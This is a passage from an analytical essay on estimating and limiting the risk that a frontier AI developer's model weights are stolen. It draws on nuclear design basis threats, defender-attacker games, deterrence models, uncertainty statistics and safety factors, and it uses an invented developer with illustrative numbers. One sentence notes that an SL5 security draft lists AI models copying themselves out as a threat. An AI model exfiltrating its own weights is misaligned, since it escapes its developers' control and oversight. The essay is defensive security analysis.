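Nuclear security has mostly avoided this calculation. Regulators instead write a design basis threat, which describes the attackers a site must be able to defeat, including their abilities and any inside help. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Energy Department and the Defense Department all use some form of it. The operator designs defenses against those attackers, and analysts estimate how well the defenses would work. The IAEA's *Nuclear security assessment methodologies for regulated facilities* (2019) covers methods for making these estimates, which countries and organizations have developed over some 30 years.

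The usual measure is system effectiveness, the probability that the defenses defeat the specified attack if it occurs. *Evaluating the Physical Protection System Design* (2007), a training text from Sandia National Laboratories, uses the probability that guards interrupt the attackers before they finish and the probability that the guards then overcome them. Multiplying the two gives the system effectiveness.

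A training module from ORNL, the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, has a worked timeline. Intruders need 130 seconds to cross the perimeter, enter a building, break into a storage room, gather the material and get out again. Guards need 50 seconds to respond. The intruders are through the storage room door after 80 seconds, so an alarm at that moment is just early enough and any later alarm is useless. Suppose sensors have a 50% chance of noticing the intruders at the perimeter, 50% at the building door and 80% at the storage room door. The chance that all three miss is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 5%, so the guards interrupt the theft 95% of the time. If they win 90% of the resulting fights, the system is about 86% effective. (The three sensor figures and the 90% are made up for illustration.)

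This calculation doesn't use the number of attacks per year, which is a great advantage because the attempt rate is probably the least reliable number in the invented developer's model. A National Research Council committee advising on the American nuclear weapons complex went further in *Understanding and Managing Risk in Security Systems* (2011). It concluded that more quantitative or more precise risk assessment was not the solution, mainly because no one has a comprehensive analytical basis for defining a creative adversary's possible strategies or their probabilities. But it thought structured ways of thinking about risk could help managers find weak points and spend money better.

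A design basis threat also gives engineers a definite attacker to build against and inspectors one to test against. A government can use secret intelligence to describe that attacker, so each company doesn't have to guess.

Expected harm depends on how often the specified attacker comes as well as how effective the defense is. A site that is 95% effective against that attacker may be very safe if the attacker comes once a century and quite unsafe if it comes every year. If top-priority campaigns against the invented developer doubled from 0.2 to 0.4 a year, a system that stopped 97.5% of them would be just as effective, but expected thefts from these campaigns would rise from 0.005 to 0.01 a year and use up the whole limit. An operator also has no duty to defend against an attacker slightly stronger than the one specified in the design basis threat, so whoever sets that cutoff is choosing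 a risk tolerance without stating it.

The committee's objection also still applies in part. To estimate the chance that an attack succeeds, analysts have to imagine what a creative attacker would do, including switching to a route nobody modeled.

The two approaches can be used together. The invented developer's targets are already requirements for system effectiveness: 99.975% against criminals, 99.6% against ordinary state operations and 97.5% against top-priority campaigns. The developer can give its engineers these figures and a description of each attacker, without the attempt rates. Its analysts keep the yearly calculation and raise the required effectiveness when they learn that attempts have become more common. RAND's levels resemble an incomplete design basis threat, since they specify the attacker but not how often the defenses must succeed.

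### A standard for the highest level

The most detailed attempt to turn SL5 into requirements comes from Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft from March. They belong to a nonprofit task force that wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on what takes years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and vetted staff. It is written as additions to NIST SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls that many high-security organizations already use.

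The design centers on a "weight enclave", a set of machines in one building that holds the weights and does all the work that needs direct access to them. Only code that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed may run there, and nobody may program interactively. The enclave sits inside a larger research network, and neither is connected to the outside world. Staff work in rooms built to a subset of American standards for handling intelligence secrets. The rooms have no wireless devices and, where possible, no windows, and nobody may be in one alone.

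Hardware also caps how fast data can leave the enclave, which gives defenders time, as the nuclear guards' timeline does. A 2-terabyte file would take about 23 days to leave through a connection limited to one megabyte a second, and a thief would have to stay unnoticed throughout. Thiergart and colleagues intend the cap to work even if nobody notices the theft, by making it take longer than any acceptable time. This assumes the weights are much larger than the output the developer needs to send out. The cap might also force a developer training one model at several sites to move data between them on encrypted disks, which may make such training impractical.

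The draft's main use case is a company that uses AI systems to do its AI research and earns more from that work than from selling access to the model. A company that depends on selling access would find the standard much harder to accept, because a network with no outside connection can't serve customers over the internet. To reach SL5 in this form, many developers would have to use their strongest model only internally.

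Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge several gaps. Current commercial AI chips don't protect the weights well enough from their host computers or from physical attacks. Nobody can reliably detect training data that an adversary has poisoned. Private companies may be unable to vet staff thoroughly enough without government help. The draft lists attempts by AI models to copy themselves out as a threat, but leaves specific measures against them to later versions.

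It also keeps RAND's wording, that SL5 "could plausibly thwart" the strongest attackers, and doesn't set a required effectiveness. Two developers could therefore both follow the standard and have very different risks. A required effectiveness would make the standard much more useful to someone with a limit to meet, though any such number should be treated with care because nobody could show today whether a design stops 90% or 97.5% of top-priority campaigns.

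Official work is at an earlier stage. At a July workshop on AI data center security, NIST (2026) scheduled the SL5 draft for the same session as a "RAND SL3 Standard" and a framework from CAISI, the US government's center for AI standards. NIST has also drafted its own publication on the subject, SP 800-239. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, an analysis on the website of the law firm Wiley, the draft is voluntary and offers an analysis of threats and gaps with basic recommendations, but regulators have often incorporated NIST's security publications into their expectations.

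### Secrets smaller than the weights

Even if a developer protected its weights perfectly, someone could still steal the knowledge of how to make them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extends RAND's framework to the techniques and know-how that make AI models better or cheaper to train. It cites an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival that steals such techniques can use them in every model it trains afterward, though it doesn't get a working model from the theft.

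They define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for the same five classes of attacker, and list 44 methods of attack. Each level includes the measures from the corresponding level for weights and adds others. Most of the additions are technical, such as encrypting every device that stores insights and banning removable drives. But from ISL2 upward, some concern staff, because a valuable idea may fit into a few sentences, and a cap on outgoing data can't stop an engineer from explaining it in conversation.

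The main defense is compartmentalization, or dividing the knowledge so that few people have all of it. At ISL2, staff tell colleagues only what they need to know. At ISL3 the company formally lists who may know what, and at ISL4 it separates the groups cryptographically. At ISL5 nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive groups, staff can't work on the secrets from home, and the company restricts their travel and may house them on site. Experts with a background in intelligence mostly considered the costly physical measures essential, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were necessary or worth the money.

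Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't say which insights need which level. A developer may reasonably choose different levels for its weights and its insights, and they give the example of SL4 for weights and ISL2 for insights. For the invented developer, the choice depends on which thieves it fears. A terrorist group that stole a training method would still need the computers, data and engineers to use it, so stolen weights would be more dangerous in its hands. A state has all of these, and may value the method more than any one model.

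The limit of 0.01 thefts a year covers only the weights, so the developer can't use it to decide how well to protect its methods. To set a limit for method theft, its analysts would have to repeat the division with the chance that a stolen method leads to a catastrophe as the denominator. That chance is even harder to estimate, because it depends on what the thief goes on to build.

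## Allowing for an attacker who adapts

The invented developer's calculations so far treat the attempt rates and attack-success probabilities as fixed. But real thieves choose whether and how to attack partly based on the defenses they expect, so improving one defense may just lead the next thief to attack elsewhere.

Suppose thieves have two routes to a set of weights, one that works 30% of the time and one that works 20% of the time. The developer then hardens the first route until it works only 5% of the time. A thief who knows both routes will switch from the first to the second, so that thief's chance of success falls from 30% to 20%. The developer has cut the risk by a third, and more spending on the first route would not reduce it further. If the developer instead assumed that thieves keep using both routes equally often, it would calculate that the risk had halved, from 25% to 12.5%.

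### Planning for the attacker's best response

A defender-attacker model includes the attacker's choice of route in the calculation. The defender moves first and divides a budget among the routes. The attacker sees the result and picks the route with the highest chance of success. The defender can predict this, so it looks for the division that makes that highest chance as low as possible. Economists call this a Stackelberg game.

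If xᵢ is the amount spent on route i, pᵢ(xᵢ) is the chance that an attempt by that route then succeeds, and B is the budget, the defender has to solve:

min over x of [ max over i of pᵢ(xᵢ) ], where x₁ + x₂ + … ≤ B

When the defender divides the money in the best way, every funded route gives the attacker the same chance of success, and no unfunded route gives a better one. If one funded route were harder than the easiest route, the defender could lower the attacker's best chance by moving a little money from the harder route to the easiest one.

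In the example, suppose each $1 million lowers the chance of success on either route by one percentage point. Hardening the first route from 30% to 5% then costs $25 million. If the developer instead splits the same $25 million, spending $17.5 million on the first route and $7.5 million on the second, the chance of success on each falls to 12.5%. The attacker's best chance is then also 12.5%, the level that hardening only the first route seemed to achieve but did not.

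The difference matters more when one route costs more to fix. Suppose lowering the chance on the second route by one percentage point costs $3 million. A planner who expected thieves to use both routes equally often would spend all $25 million on the cheaper first route and leave a 20% chance on the second. Spending $13.75 million on the first route and $11.25 million on the second would bring both to 16.25%.

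The invented developer therefore has to meet each target attack-success probability on the route most likely to succeed for that class of attacker. If top-priority state campaigns succeed 1% of the time by each of nine routes and 20% of the time by a tenth, the developer should plan for 20%, which is well above its 2.5% target.

Routes that nobody at the developer has thought of are a bigger problem, because the developer spends nothing on defending them. If the two-route developer had overlooked a third route that works 15% of the time, the first $20 million would bring the two known routes down to 15%, and the last $5 million would buy no protection against a thief who knew about the third.

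### Power lines, borders and airports

Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, applied models of this kind to American infrastructure. Some of their models have a third stage, in which the defender makes the best of whatever survives the attack:

min over defenses [ max over attacks [ min over responses of the cost ] ]

They tested this defender-attacker-defender model on a hypothetical power grid with 69 lines. The attackers could cut four lines, and the defender could make eight invulnerable. With no defense, the worst attack cost about $915,000 an hour in unmet electricity demand. A natural rule of thumb, protecting the four lines in that attack first and then choosing the other four as well as possible, reduced the cost to about $538,000. The best set of eight lines included only two of the four in the original worst attack and reduced the cost to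 about $421,000.

A developer follows much the same rule of thumb if it hires testers to break in and then fixes the weaknesses they used. Those weaknesses are real, but the next thief will face the repaired defenses. The developer has to look for the best attack against those defenses too, and may find that it should have spent the money elsewhere.

The third stage is less useful against weight theft. A grid operator can reroute electricity around a broken line, but a developer can respond only while the theft is in progress.

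The three-stage problem is also hard to solve. In 2006, Brown and colleagues could solve it for a modest test grid but not for a full-scale one. In *Solving Defender-Attacker-Defender Models for Infrastructure Defense* (2011), Alderson, Brown and colleagues formulated a realistic version for a transportation network.

Brown and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the defenses perfectly. They consider this prudent because an attacker who knows less can do no more damage than the model predicts. But a defender who plans only for a fully informed attacker may overlook the value of secrecy. In another example, they modeled an infiltrator crossing the border near Yuma, Arizona. Without new security measures, the chance of detection was 4%. Two checkpoints, an observation post, two road patrols, a helicopter and sensors on up to 15 stretches of road raised the chance to only 11%, because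 the infiltrator could see them all and choose a route with them in mind. One hidden sensor field and two surprise roadblocks raised it to 60%.

Brown and colleagues have little confidence in the absolute figures and expect infiltrators to catch on eventually. Hidden alarms could help an AI developer in the same way, but only until a former employee reveals them.

Against an attacker who can study the defenses, randomizing them works for longer than keeping a fixed plan secret. If a guard who can watch only one of two doors always watches the front, a thief who has observed the building for a week will use the back. If the guard instead tosses a coin each night to choose a door, the thief can learn everything about the routine except that night's result, and will meet the guard half the time at either door.

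Pita, Bellamane and colleagues (2009) describe two programs that schedule guards by solving Stackelberg games. ARMOR randomized checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport, and IRIS assigned federal air marshals to flights. After the airport adopted ARMOR, its police reported more arrests for offenses such as carrying drugs or concealed firearms. This is weak evidence about ARMOR's effect on terrorism, since the arrests were for other crimes and the police may have changed other things at the same time. An AI developer with one inspection team and many data centers could still easily borrow the idea by choosing at random which to inspect.

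### Whether to attack at all

Thieves also decide whether an attempt is worth making. In the simplest model, a state attacks if

attack-success probability × value of the prize > cost of the campaign

The state breaks even when its chance of success equals the cost of the campaign divided by the value of the weights. A $100 million campaign to steal weights worth $2 billion is therefore worthwhile only if it has more than a 5% chance of success. If the weights are worth $10 billion, the threshold falls to 1%.

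| Value of the weights to the state (invented) | Break-even chance, $100 million campaign | Break-even chance, $50 million campaign |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 5% | 2.5% |
| $4 billion | 2.5% | 1.25% |
| $10 billion | 1% | 0.5% |

The security needed to deter a theft thus rises with the value of the model, even if the thieves have not improved. A state that was deterred this year could find an attack worthwhile once the developer trains a more valuable model, with every defense still in place.

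Top-priority campaigns against the invented developer now succeed 60% of the time, so a $100 million campaign pays off for any state that values the weights at more than about $167 million. If the developer cut that success rate to its 2.5% target, the campaign would pay off only for states that value the weights at more than $4 billion. Other states would stop trying, and the theft rate would fall further than the developer's formula predicts, because the formula keeps the attempt rate at 0.2 a year however strong the defenses are.

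The developer shouldn't count on deterrence in its calculations. An intelligence agency may already be paying its hackers, so one more campaign may cost it little. The agency may also underestimate the defenses and attack even when its chances are poor. If it gives up, it may steal from another developer instead. The team therefore keeps 0.2 in its formula and treats any deterrence as extra safety.

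Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, work out a more detailed condition for deterrence. In their game, an attacker chooses how much effort to put into searching for a flaw in an AI system. The defender has already invested in finding flaws first and in repairing the system quickly after a break-in. The attacker gives up if

discovery rate × repair rate ≥ attacker's gain per unit of time × search productivity ÷ cost of searching

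Search productivity is the rate at which a unit of the attacker's effort finds the flaw. A defender that gets only partway to the threshold still faces a substantial risk. Under the formula, if the product of the discovery and repair rates is half what is required, the attacker succeeds 29% of the time. If it is a quarter, the attacker succeeds 50% of the time.

Full deterrence may also cost the defender more than it saves. Majumdar and Chavan hold the repair rate fixed and find three outcomes. If discovery is cheap, the defender buys just enough to deter the attacker. If it is moderately expensive, the defender buys some but still expects attacks. If it is very expensive, the defender buys no more than it already has. A defender that counts only its own losses may buy less discovery than one that also counts losses to others.

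Their game is about AI systems in general, and the half about repair fits weight theft poorly. Quick repair deters an attacker who can profit only while the break-in lasts, but stolen weights stay useful after the developer has fixed the vulnerability. The closest equivalent to repair is the release of better models that make the stolen one obsolete, which the developer only partly controls.

Stronger defenses may also prompt attackers to invest. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models attackers who can use AI to erode a company's defenses. The more the company has invested in defense, the more there is to erode, so the attacker gains more from each additional investment in AI. A developer that strengthens its defenses could therefore face fewer but better-equipped thieves.

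### The dispute over probabilities for intelligent attackers

If thieves respond to defenses, analysts may not be able to assign useful probabilities to what they will do. American researchers argued for years about whether analysts could do this for bioterrorism.

In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security assessed the risk of terrorists releasing each of 28 biological agents. Experts estimated the probabilities of the terrorists' decisions, and a computer combined them in an event tree, a branching diagram of possible sequences of events that engineers also use to analyze reactor accidents. A National Research Council committee reviewed the method in a 2008 report that includes *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*. The committee found mathematical mistakes, but its more basic criticism was that the probability of an intelligent adversary choosing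 a particular action "should be an output of analysis, not an input". It recommended against basing decisions on the assessment until the department corrected it.

The committee also objected to how the assessment handled repeated attacks. It argued that every assumption and number in the model would change after the first attack. The same is true of weight theft. The invented developer's 70% chance of at least one theft in five years assumes that a theft changes nobody's behavior, which is implausible for both the developer and the thieves.

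The committee recommended supplementing event trees with models in which terrorists choose whatever best serves their aims. Three of the researchers behind the power-grid study contributed one such model.

In the same year, Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, criticized the formula that many American agencies used to set priorities for defending infrastructure. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the chance that it succeeds, and consequence is the harm that follows. The invented developer uses the same formula when it multiplies its attempt rates, attack-success probabilities and 1% chance that a theft leads to a catastrophe.

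The formula can be wrong when its factors depend on each other. Suppose a developer's defenses stop 90% of attempts in most months but only 40% in the month when it moves to a new data center. The average probability that an attack succeeds is then about 14% over the year. If one thief a year attacks in a random month, the formula correctly gives 0.14 thefts a year. If the thief waits for the move, the true figure is 0.6, but the formula still gives 0.14 because it multiplies averages and does not account for the attempt coming when the defenses are weakest. SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* quotes Cox's suggested replacement, a model in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response, as in the two-route example.

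Ezell and colleagues (2010) defended the older approach and considered expected harm a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. They argued that all probabilities, whether for terrorists, storms or machines, depend on what the analyst currently knows.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that attackers, unlike storms, can respond to a risk assessment. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood and the attacker learns the ranking. An attacker who expects the defender to be ready for the top two and expects the bottom two to fail will choose the third, which makes the ranking wrong. Another attacker might trust the experts and try whichever attack they think is most likely to succeed, in which case any ranking, even a random one, would come true.

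Attackers can do their own research, so keeping the ranking secret doesn't solve the problem. In Brown and Cox's example, an attacker has the resources for only one of two attacks. Both sides believe attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance. Without any defense, a successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can protect one of the two targets heavily, cutting the deaths there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, cutting the deaths to 200,000 at whichever is attacked.

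Suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, in which case the attacker uses it. Otherwise the attacker tries A, which works 30% of the time. Protecting both lightly then saves 576,000 lives on average, while protecting B heavily saves 540,000. A defender that put everything into protecting B because B is more likely to work would therefore choose the wrong defense. Its estimates were correct given what it knew, but the attacker would know more by the time of the attack.

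Brown and Cox recommend that a defender list all the attack probabilities consistent with what it knows, and choose the defense whose worst expected loss across that list is smallest. This approach, called robust optimization, can make a defender spend heavily on remote possibilities if the list is too broad.

Ezell objected that toy examples don't prove that the critics' methods would work on a problem as large as terrorism. That is fair, but a single counterexample is enough to refute the general claim that attackers can be treated like storms. The critics have the better argument when a defender is choosing between defenses, because each choice changes what the attacker will do. Their case against ever estimating attempt rates is weaker. The invented developer still needs those estimates to check whether it is within its yearly limit, but it should model the thieves' responses when it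 decides what to change.

### What nobody knows about the thieves

Some of the most useful parts of these games need little information about the attacker's aims. Every route leads to the same file, so a thief who would need the same resources for every route will prefer the one most likely to work. The developer can therefore make the routes equally likely to succeed without knowing how much anyone values the weights.

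Deterrence, by contrast, depends directly on how much the attacker values the weights. An analyst who can't tell whether a state values them at $2 billion or $10 billion can't say whether the developer needs to keep the state's chance of success below 5% or below 1%. Analysts also can't infer the value from past thefts, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case.

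Some game theorists avoid the problem by assuming that the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a study of when developers should release AI models, uses this assumption in a game between a defender and an adversary who race to deal with the same software flaws. The assumption is plausible for a terrorist who wants to do as much damage as possible, but a state that steals a model to save years of research may gain billions of dollars without hurting anyone. The harm to victims doesn't indicate how much that state would pay for the weights. Such games can also be hard to solve. In this one, the number of situations to analyze grows exponentially with the number of flaws, so the calculation is feasible only for a limited number of flaws.

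Analysts also have to guess what thieves can see. A developer may do best to reveal how strong its defenses are while hiding how they work. A secret alarm can catch thieves but can't deter them. If independent testers have failed to steal the weights, the developer could announce that without explaining what stopped them. Brown and Cox similarly suggest that revealing credible information about countermeasures can sometimes reduce the threat.

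It is just as hard for a developer to judge how long a foreign agency is prepared to wait. The thief who waited for the data center to move succeeded 60% of the time, while one who needed the weights sooner might have had a 10% chance. But the developer can assume that someone will wait, and can strengthen its defenses during predictable periods of weakness.

Few published game-theoretic models deal specifically with weight theft. The closest is *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), which models an intruder who already controls a server. It does not address how a thief chooses a target or what the weights are worth.

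### An expiry date for the estimates

Even a good estimate of what attackers can do may soon be out of date, because attackers are using AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes hacking operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A political activist, several criminals and a state spy each sustained campaigns against multiple victims, which would have required many skilled people a year earlier. The company's investigators no longer treat the sophistication of an attack as a reliable sign of who is behind it. They also say the burden of detection is shifting back to defenders, because attackers can now adapt to a new defense much faster.

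Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable, and it sees only the misuse of its own models, so the cases can't be used to estimate how common such attackers are. They do show that the boundaries between classes of attacker can move. RAND defines its classes as thresholds along a continuum, and a small group can use AI to cross one without adding staff.

If AI made criminal groups as effective as ordinary state operations, their chance of success against the invented developer would rise from 0.5% to 10%. Their four attempts a year would then produce 0.4 expected thefts, more than the present total for all three classes. AI could also halve the cost of a state's campaign from $100 million to $50 million. The developer would then have to halve the state's chance of success to keep deterring it.

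Downloadable models give some indication of how fast this could happen, because nobody can monitor or ban the hackers who use them. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of research on such models, the best downloadable model in October 2026 matched the hacking skills of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two groups used different tests and models, so the results don't show that the lag grew between July and October.

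Both lags suggest that hacking skills now available only under supervision will be available to anyone within months, though neither lag measures the chance of stealing weights. AISI's simulated networks, for example, had no active defenders. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. A frontier developer is unusually well placed to use that time because its strongest model can search for flaws before thieves have anything comparable.

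An estimate of attack success should therefore have an expiry date. The invented developer chooses four months, the short end of AISI's range, which fits the quarterly reports its head of security already makes to the board. The estimate expires earlier if a downloadable model is much better at hacking than earlier ones, if the developer trains a more valuable model, or if someone discovers a serious attempt to steal the weights. Once the estimate expires, the head of security can't use it to claim the developer is within its limit.

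## Comparing an uncertain estimate with the limit

Suppose the invented developer installs new controls and its analysts estimate the theft rate again. Every input is uncertain, so their estimate is a range. The median is 0.005 thefts a year, meaning they think the true rate is equally likely to be above or below that number. The 95th percentile is 0.05, meaning they see a 5% chance that the true rate is higher. With a limit of 0.01 thefts a year, the developer passes if it uses the median and fails if it uses the 95th percentile.

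The analysts describe their uncertainty with a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve. This is a common choice for a quantity that comes from multiplying several uncertain inputs. The distribution is lopsided. The true rate is as likely to be more than ten times the median as less than a tenth of it, but the high values raise the average much more than the low values reduce it. The spread of the logarithm, σ, determines the mean:

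σ = ln(0.05 ÷ 0.005) ÷ 1.645 = 1.40

mean = 0.005 × exp(σ² ÷ 2) = 0.0133

On a bell curve, the 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. The same spread gives a 31% chance that the true rate exceeds 0.01.

| Number compared with the limit of 0.01 | Thefts per year (invented) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.005 | Passes at half the limit |
| Mean | 0.0133 | Fails by a third |
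| 95th percentile | 0.05 | Fails fivefold |

### The case for each number

The median is easy to explain and doesn't depend on the extreme values that experts know least about. That is also its weakness, because the median can stay the same even if the expected number of thefts rises sharply. If the analysts raised their 95th percentile from 0.05 to 0.5 and left the median alone, the developer would still pass, even though the mean would rise to 0.25 thefts a year, slightly more than the 0.24 expected before the new controls.

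The mean is the right figure to compare with the limit because of how the board set that limit. The board tolerates one catastrophe in 10,000 years, and its analysts expect 1% of thefts to lead to one. The expected rate of catastrophes is therefore 1% of the mean theft rate, or about one in 7,500 years. If 1,000 developers had exactly this evidence and their analysts were well calibrated, they would together suffer about 13 thefts a year, more than the 10 the limit allows.

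*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) likewise bases its proposed misuse thresholds on expected harm. Its formula resembles the one for the theft rate, with the harm per successful attack as an extra factor. The formula requires a number for every input, and the paper describes most of its inputs for cyberattacks as illustrative. For biological weapons, it finds the evidence too limited to support any threshold.

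A developer that already holds weights can't decline to answer in the same way, because keeping them while it waits for better evidence is also a decision. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes the general point that people managing risk have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities when doing nothing is itself one of the options.

The mean's main weakness is its sensitivity to the upper tail. Doubling the 95th percentile to 0.1 while keeping the median at 0.005 would double the mean to 0.026. Engineers have the same problem with the strength of materials. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) explains that test data often can't show which of two distributions is right. The choice has little effect on the middle of the range but can make a very large difference at the extremes.

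Using an upper bound, such as the 95th percentile, addresses three worries about using the mean. First, the analysts work for a company that wants to pass. With an upper bound, they have to show what they can rule out, so vague evidence counts against the company. Second, theft is irreversible. A developer that overestimates the risk can relax its defenses later, but one that underestimates it can't recover the weights. The third worry is accountability. If the mean were exactly at the limit, there would be a 24% chance, with this spread, that the true rate was above it. People who would bear the harm might reasonably ask for more assurance than that.

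But requiring an upper bound to fall below the limit can rule out the safer option. Suppose one design has a theft rate known to be almost exactly 0.009. Another has a median of 0.001 and a 95th percentile of 0.011, which gives a mean of 0.0029. The first design passes the upper-bound test and the second fails, although the first would lead to about three times as many thefts on average. The choice of percentile for the bound is also arbitrary. For the invented developer, the 90th percentile is 0.03 and the 99th is 0.13.

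The mean is the better starting point because the tolerance limits expected harm. The concerns that favor the upper bound are still valid, and a safety margin can address some of them.

### What American nuclear regulators compare

The NRC's *RG 1.174, Rev. 3*, which guides operators who want to change a reactor, also starts with the mean. The operator runs the uncertainty in the inputs through the risk model and compares the mean result with the NRC's guidelines on core damage and early releases.

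The NRC considers this adequate for uncertainty about inputs, such as how often a pump fails, but not for uncertainty about the model. The operator also has to show that reasonable alternative assumptions wouldn't significantly change the result, and must look in particular for assumptions that would push it toward failing the guideline. An alternative is reasonable if experts broadly accept it and its technical basis is at least as sound as the original's. For risks missing from the model, the operator can extend the analysis, accept a stricter guideline or argue that the omission doesn't matter for this decision.

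The guidance also warns that multiplying mean probabilities can give the wrong result when the uncertainties behind them are not independent. Suppose an AI developer protects its weights with two locks of the same make. Its analysts think that each lock fails either 1% of the time or 19% of the time, with equal probability, so the mean is 10%. Multiplying the two means gives a 1% chance that both fail. But the locks share a design, so they have the same failure rate. The chance that both fail is therefore the average of 0.01% (1% squared) and 3.61% (19% squared), or about 1.8%.

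The NRC calls the lines between its risk categories "intentionally blurry", which leaves its staff room for judgment. It is stricter with operators that can approve certain changes themselves. If their figures exceed the guidelines, they can't argue that they meet the guidelines anyway and must take the case to the NRC. AI developers mostly approve their own decisions, so they should follow the stricter rule.

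### When the model itself is wrong

A risk model gives the probability of theft on the assumption that the model is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that drops this assumption. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument behind the estimate is sound, then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose that after more security work, the invented developer's model gives a 0.1% yearly chance of theft. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance the model is unsound, perhaps because it omits a forgotten copy of the weights on a test server. In that case, the yearly chance of theft would be 20%, about what it was before any of the new controls. The overall yearly chance is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 20%, or about 1.1%. That is eleven times the model's figure, and more than nine tenths of it comes from the possibility that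 the model is wrong.

When the estimate is this low, improving defenses that the model already includes barely reduces the total. Cutting the model's estimate from 0.1% to 0.01% would lower the total only from 1.1% to 1.0%, while halving the chance that the model is unsound would lower it to 0.6%.

A 5% chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues collected error rates from several fields. Audits of working spreadsheets found errors in about 88%, and roughly 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were flawed. Many such errors are harmless, but some are serious. In 1954 an American nuclear test, Castle Bravo, yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers' model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy.

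Their main examples come from particle physics, where some people feared that new colliders could destroy the Earth. One analysis put a limit of 2 in a billion a year on the risk from a collider at Brookhaven in New York. Its argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance that the argument was flawed. The safety case did turn out to be flawed, because it relied on the Earth and other bodies having survived similar natural collisions, and nobody would be alive to observe a planet that had not survived. Two researchers noticed and corrected this after the collider had run for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, though it depended on another complicated model. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist later spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a disaster at the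 Large Hadron Collider. A number that small is almost useless as a measure of the risk, because the chance of a mistake in the reasoning is so much larger.

Those arguments concerned laws of nature, which don't change in response to the analysis. A model of weight theft has to predict attackers who look for whatever it left out, so it is probably much more likely to be unsound.

If the estimate is 0.1%, an unknown error probably means the true risk is higher, because almost any other figure is higher. A moderate estimate could just as easily be too high as too low, and the correction barely matters when the estimate is already 21%. A harder problem is that nobody knows the chance of theft if the risk model is wrong, which Ord and colleagues concede is the most difficult term to estimate. Even so, a developer that has to write down a rough value for this chance can no longer treat it as zero.

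A developer can reduce either part of the error term. To make a flaw less likely, Ord and colleagues recommend estimating the same risk by independent methods, having other people repeat the calculation, and setting a team that argues for danger against one that tries to be objective. They also suggest testing a model's predictions of smaller, more common events. The hypothetical developer could compare predicted and actual break-ins to its less important systems.

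The developer can also limit the damage if its risk model is wrong. Hansson imagines a ship that a risk analysis has shown to be practically unsinkable, so that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars per life saved. He argues that a good engineer would still include them, because the analysis may be mistaken. The invented developer's equivalent might be a cap on outgoing data that is unnecessary according to its risk model. If the cap stopped half of the thefts that would otherwise occur when the model is wrong, it would cut the error term from 1% to 0.5%.

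### Safety factors and stacked caution

Engineers used safety factors to allow for their own mistakes long before they had risk models. With a safety factor of 2, they design a bridge to bear twice the greatest load they expect. Hansson traces the term to a book from 1858 and lists five things the factors are meant to cover: heavier loads than expected, weaker materials, imperfect theories of failure, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Data can provide probabilities for the first two, at least away from the extremes. The other three are errors in the calculation or the theory behind it, and Hansson doubts that a calculation can account for the possibility that it is wrong.

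*Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) sorts 24 principles of safety engineering into four groups, one of which is such reserves. It explains many of the principles by distinguishing risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. On this view, a safety factor remains useful even after someone has calculated a probability.

The size of the safety factor is hard to choose. *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* describes the multipliers used in civil engineering as time-tested, but nobody has one like that for weight theft. Without one, analysts may try to be safe by choosing a pessimistic value for every input, which can produce absurd results.

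Suppose the invented developer's theft rate is the product of five independent lognormal inputs with equal spreads. To match the overall range of 0.005 to 0.05, each input's 95th percentile must be 2.8 times its median. If the analysts use the 95th percentile for all five, they multiply the median rate by 2.8 five times, or by about 172. The result is 0.86 thefts a year, more than three times the rate before the developer installed any new controls. All five inputs are unlikely to be that bad at once. The general formula for n such inputs is

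percentile of the product = Φ(1.645 × √n)

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. For five inputs this is Φ(3.68), close to the 99.99th percentile. The analysts meant to accept a 1 in 20 chance of underestimating the rate, and ended up with about 1 in 8,500.

This depends on the inputs being independent. If all five came from the same overconfident expert and were wrong together, the stacked result would be the true 95th percentile. Analysts therefore need to know where the inputs came from to tell how cautious the result is.

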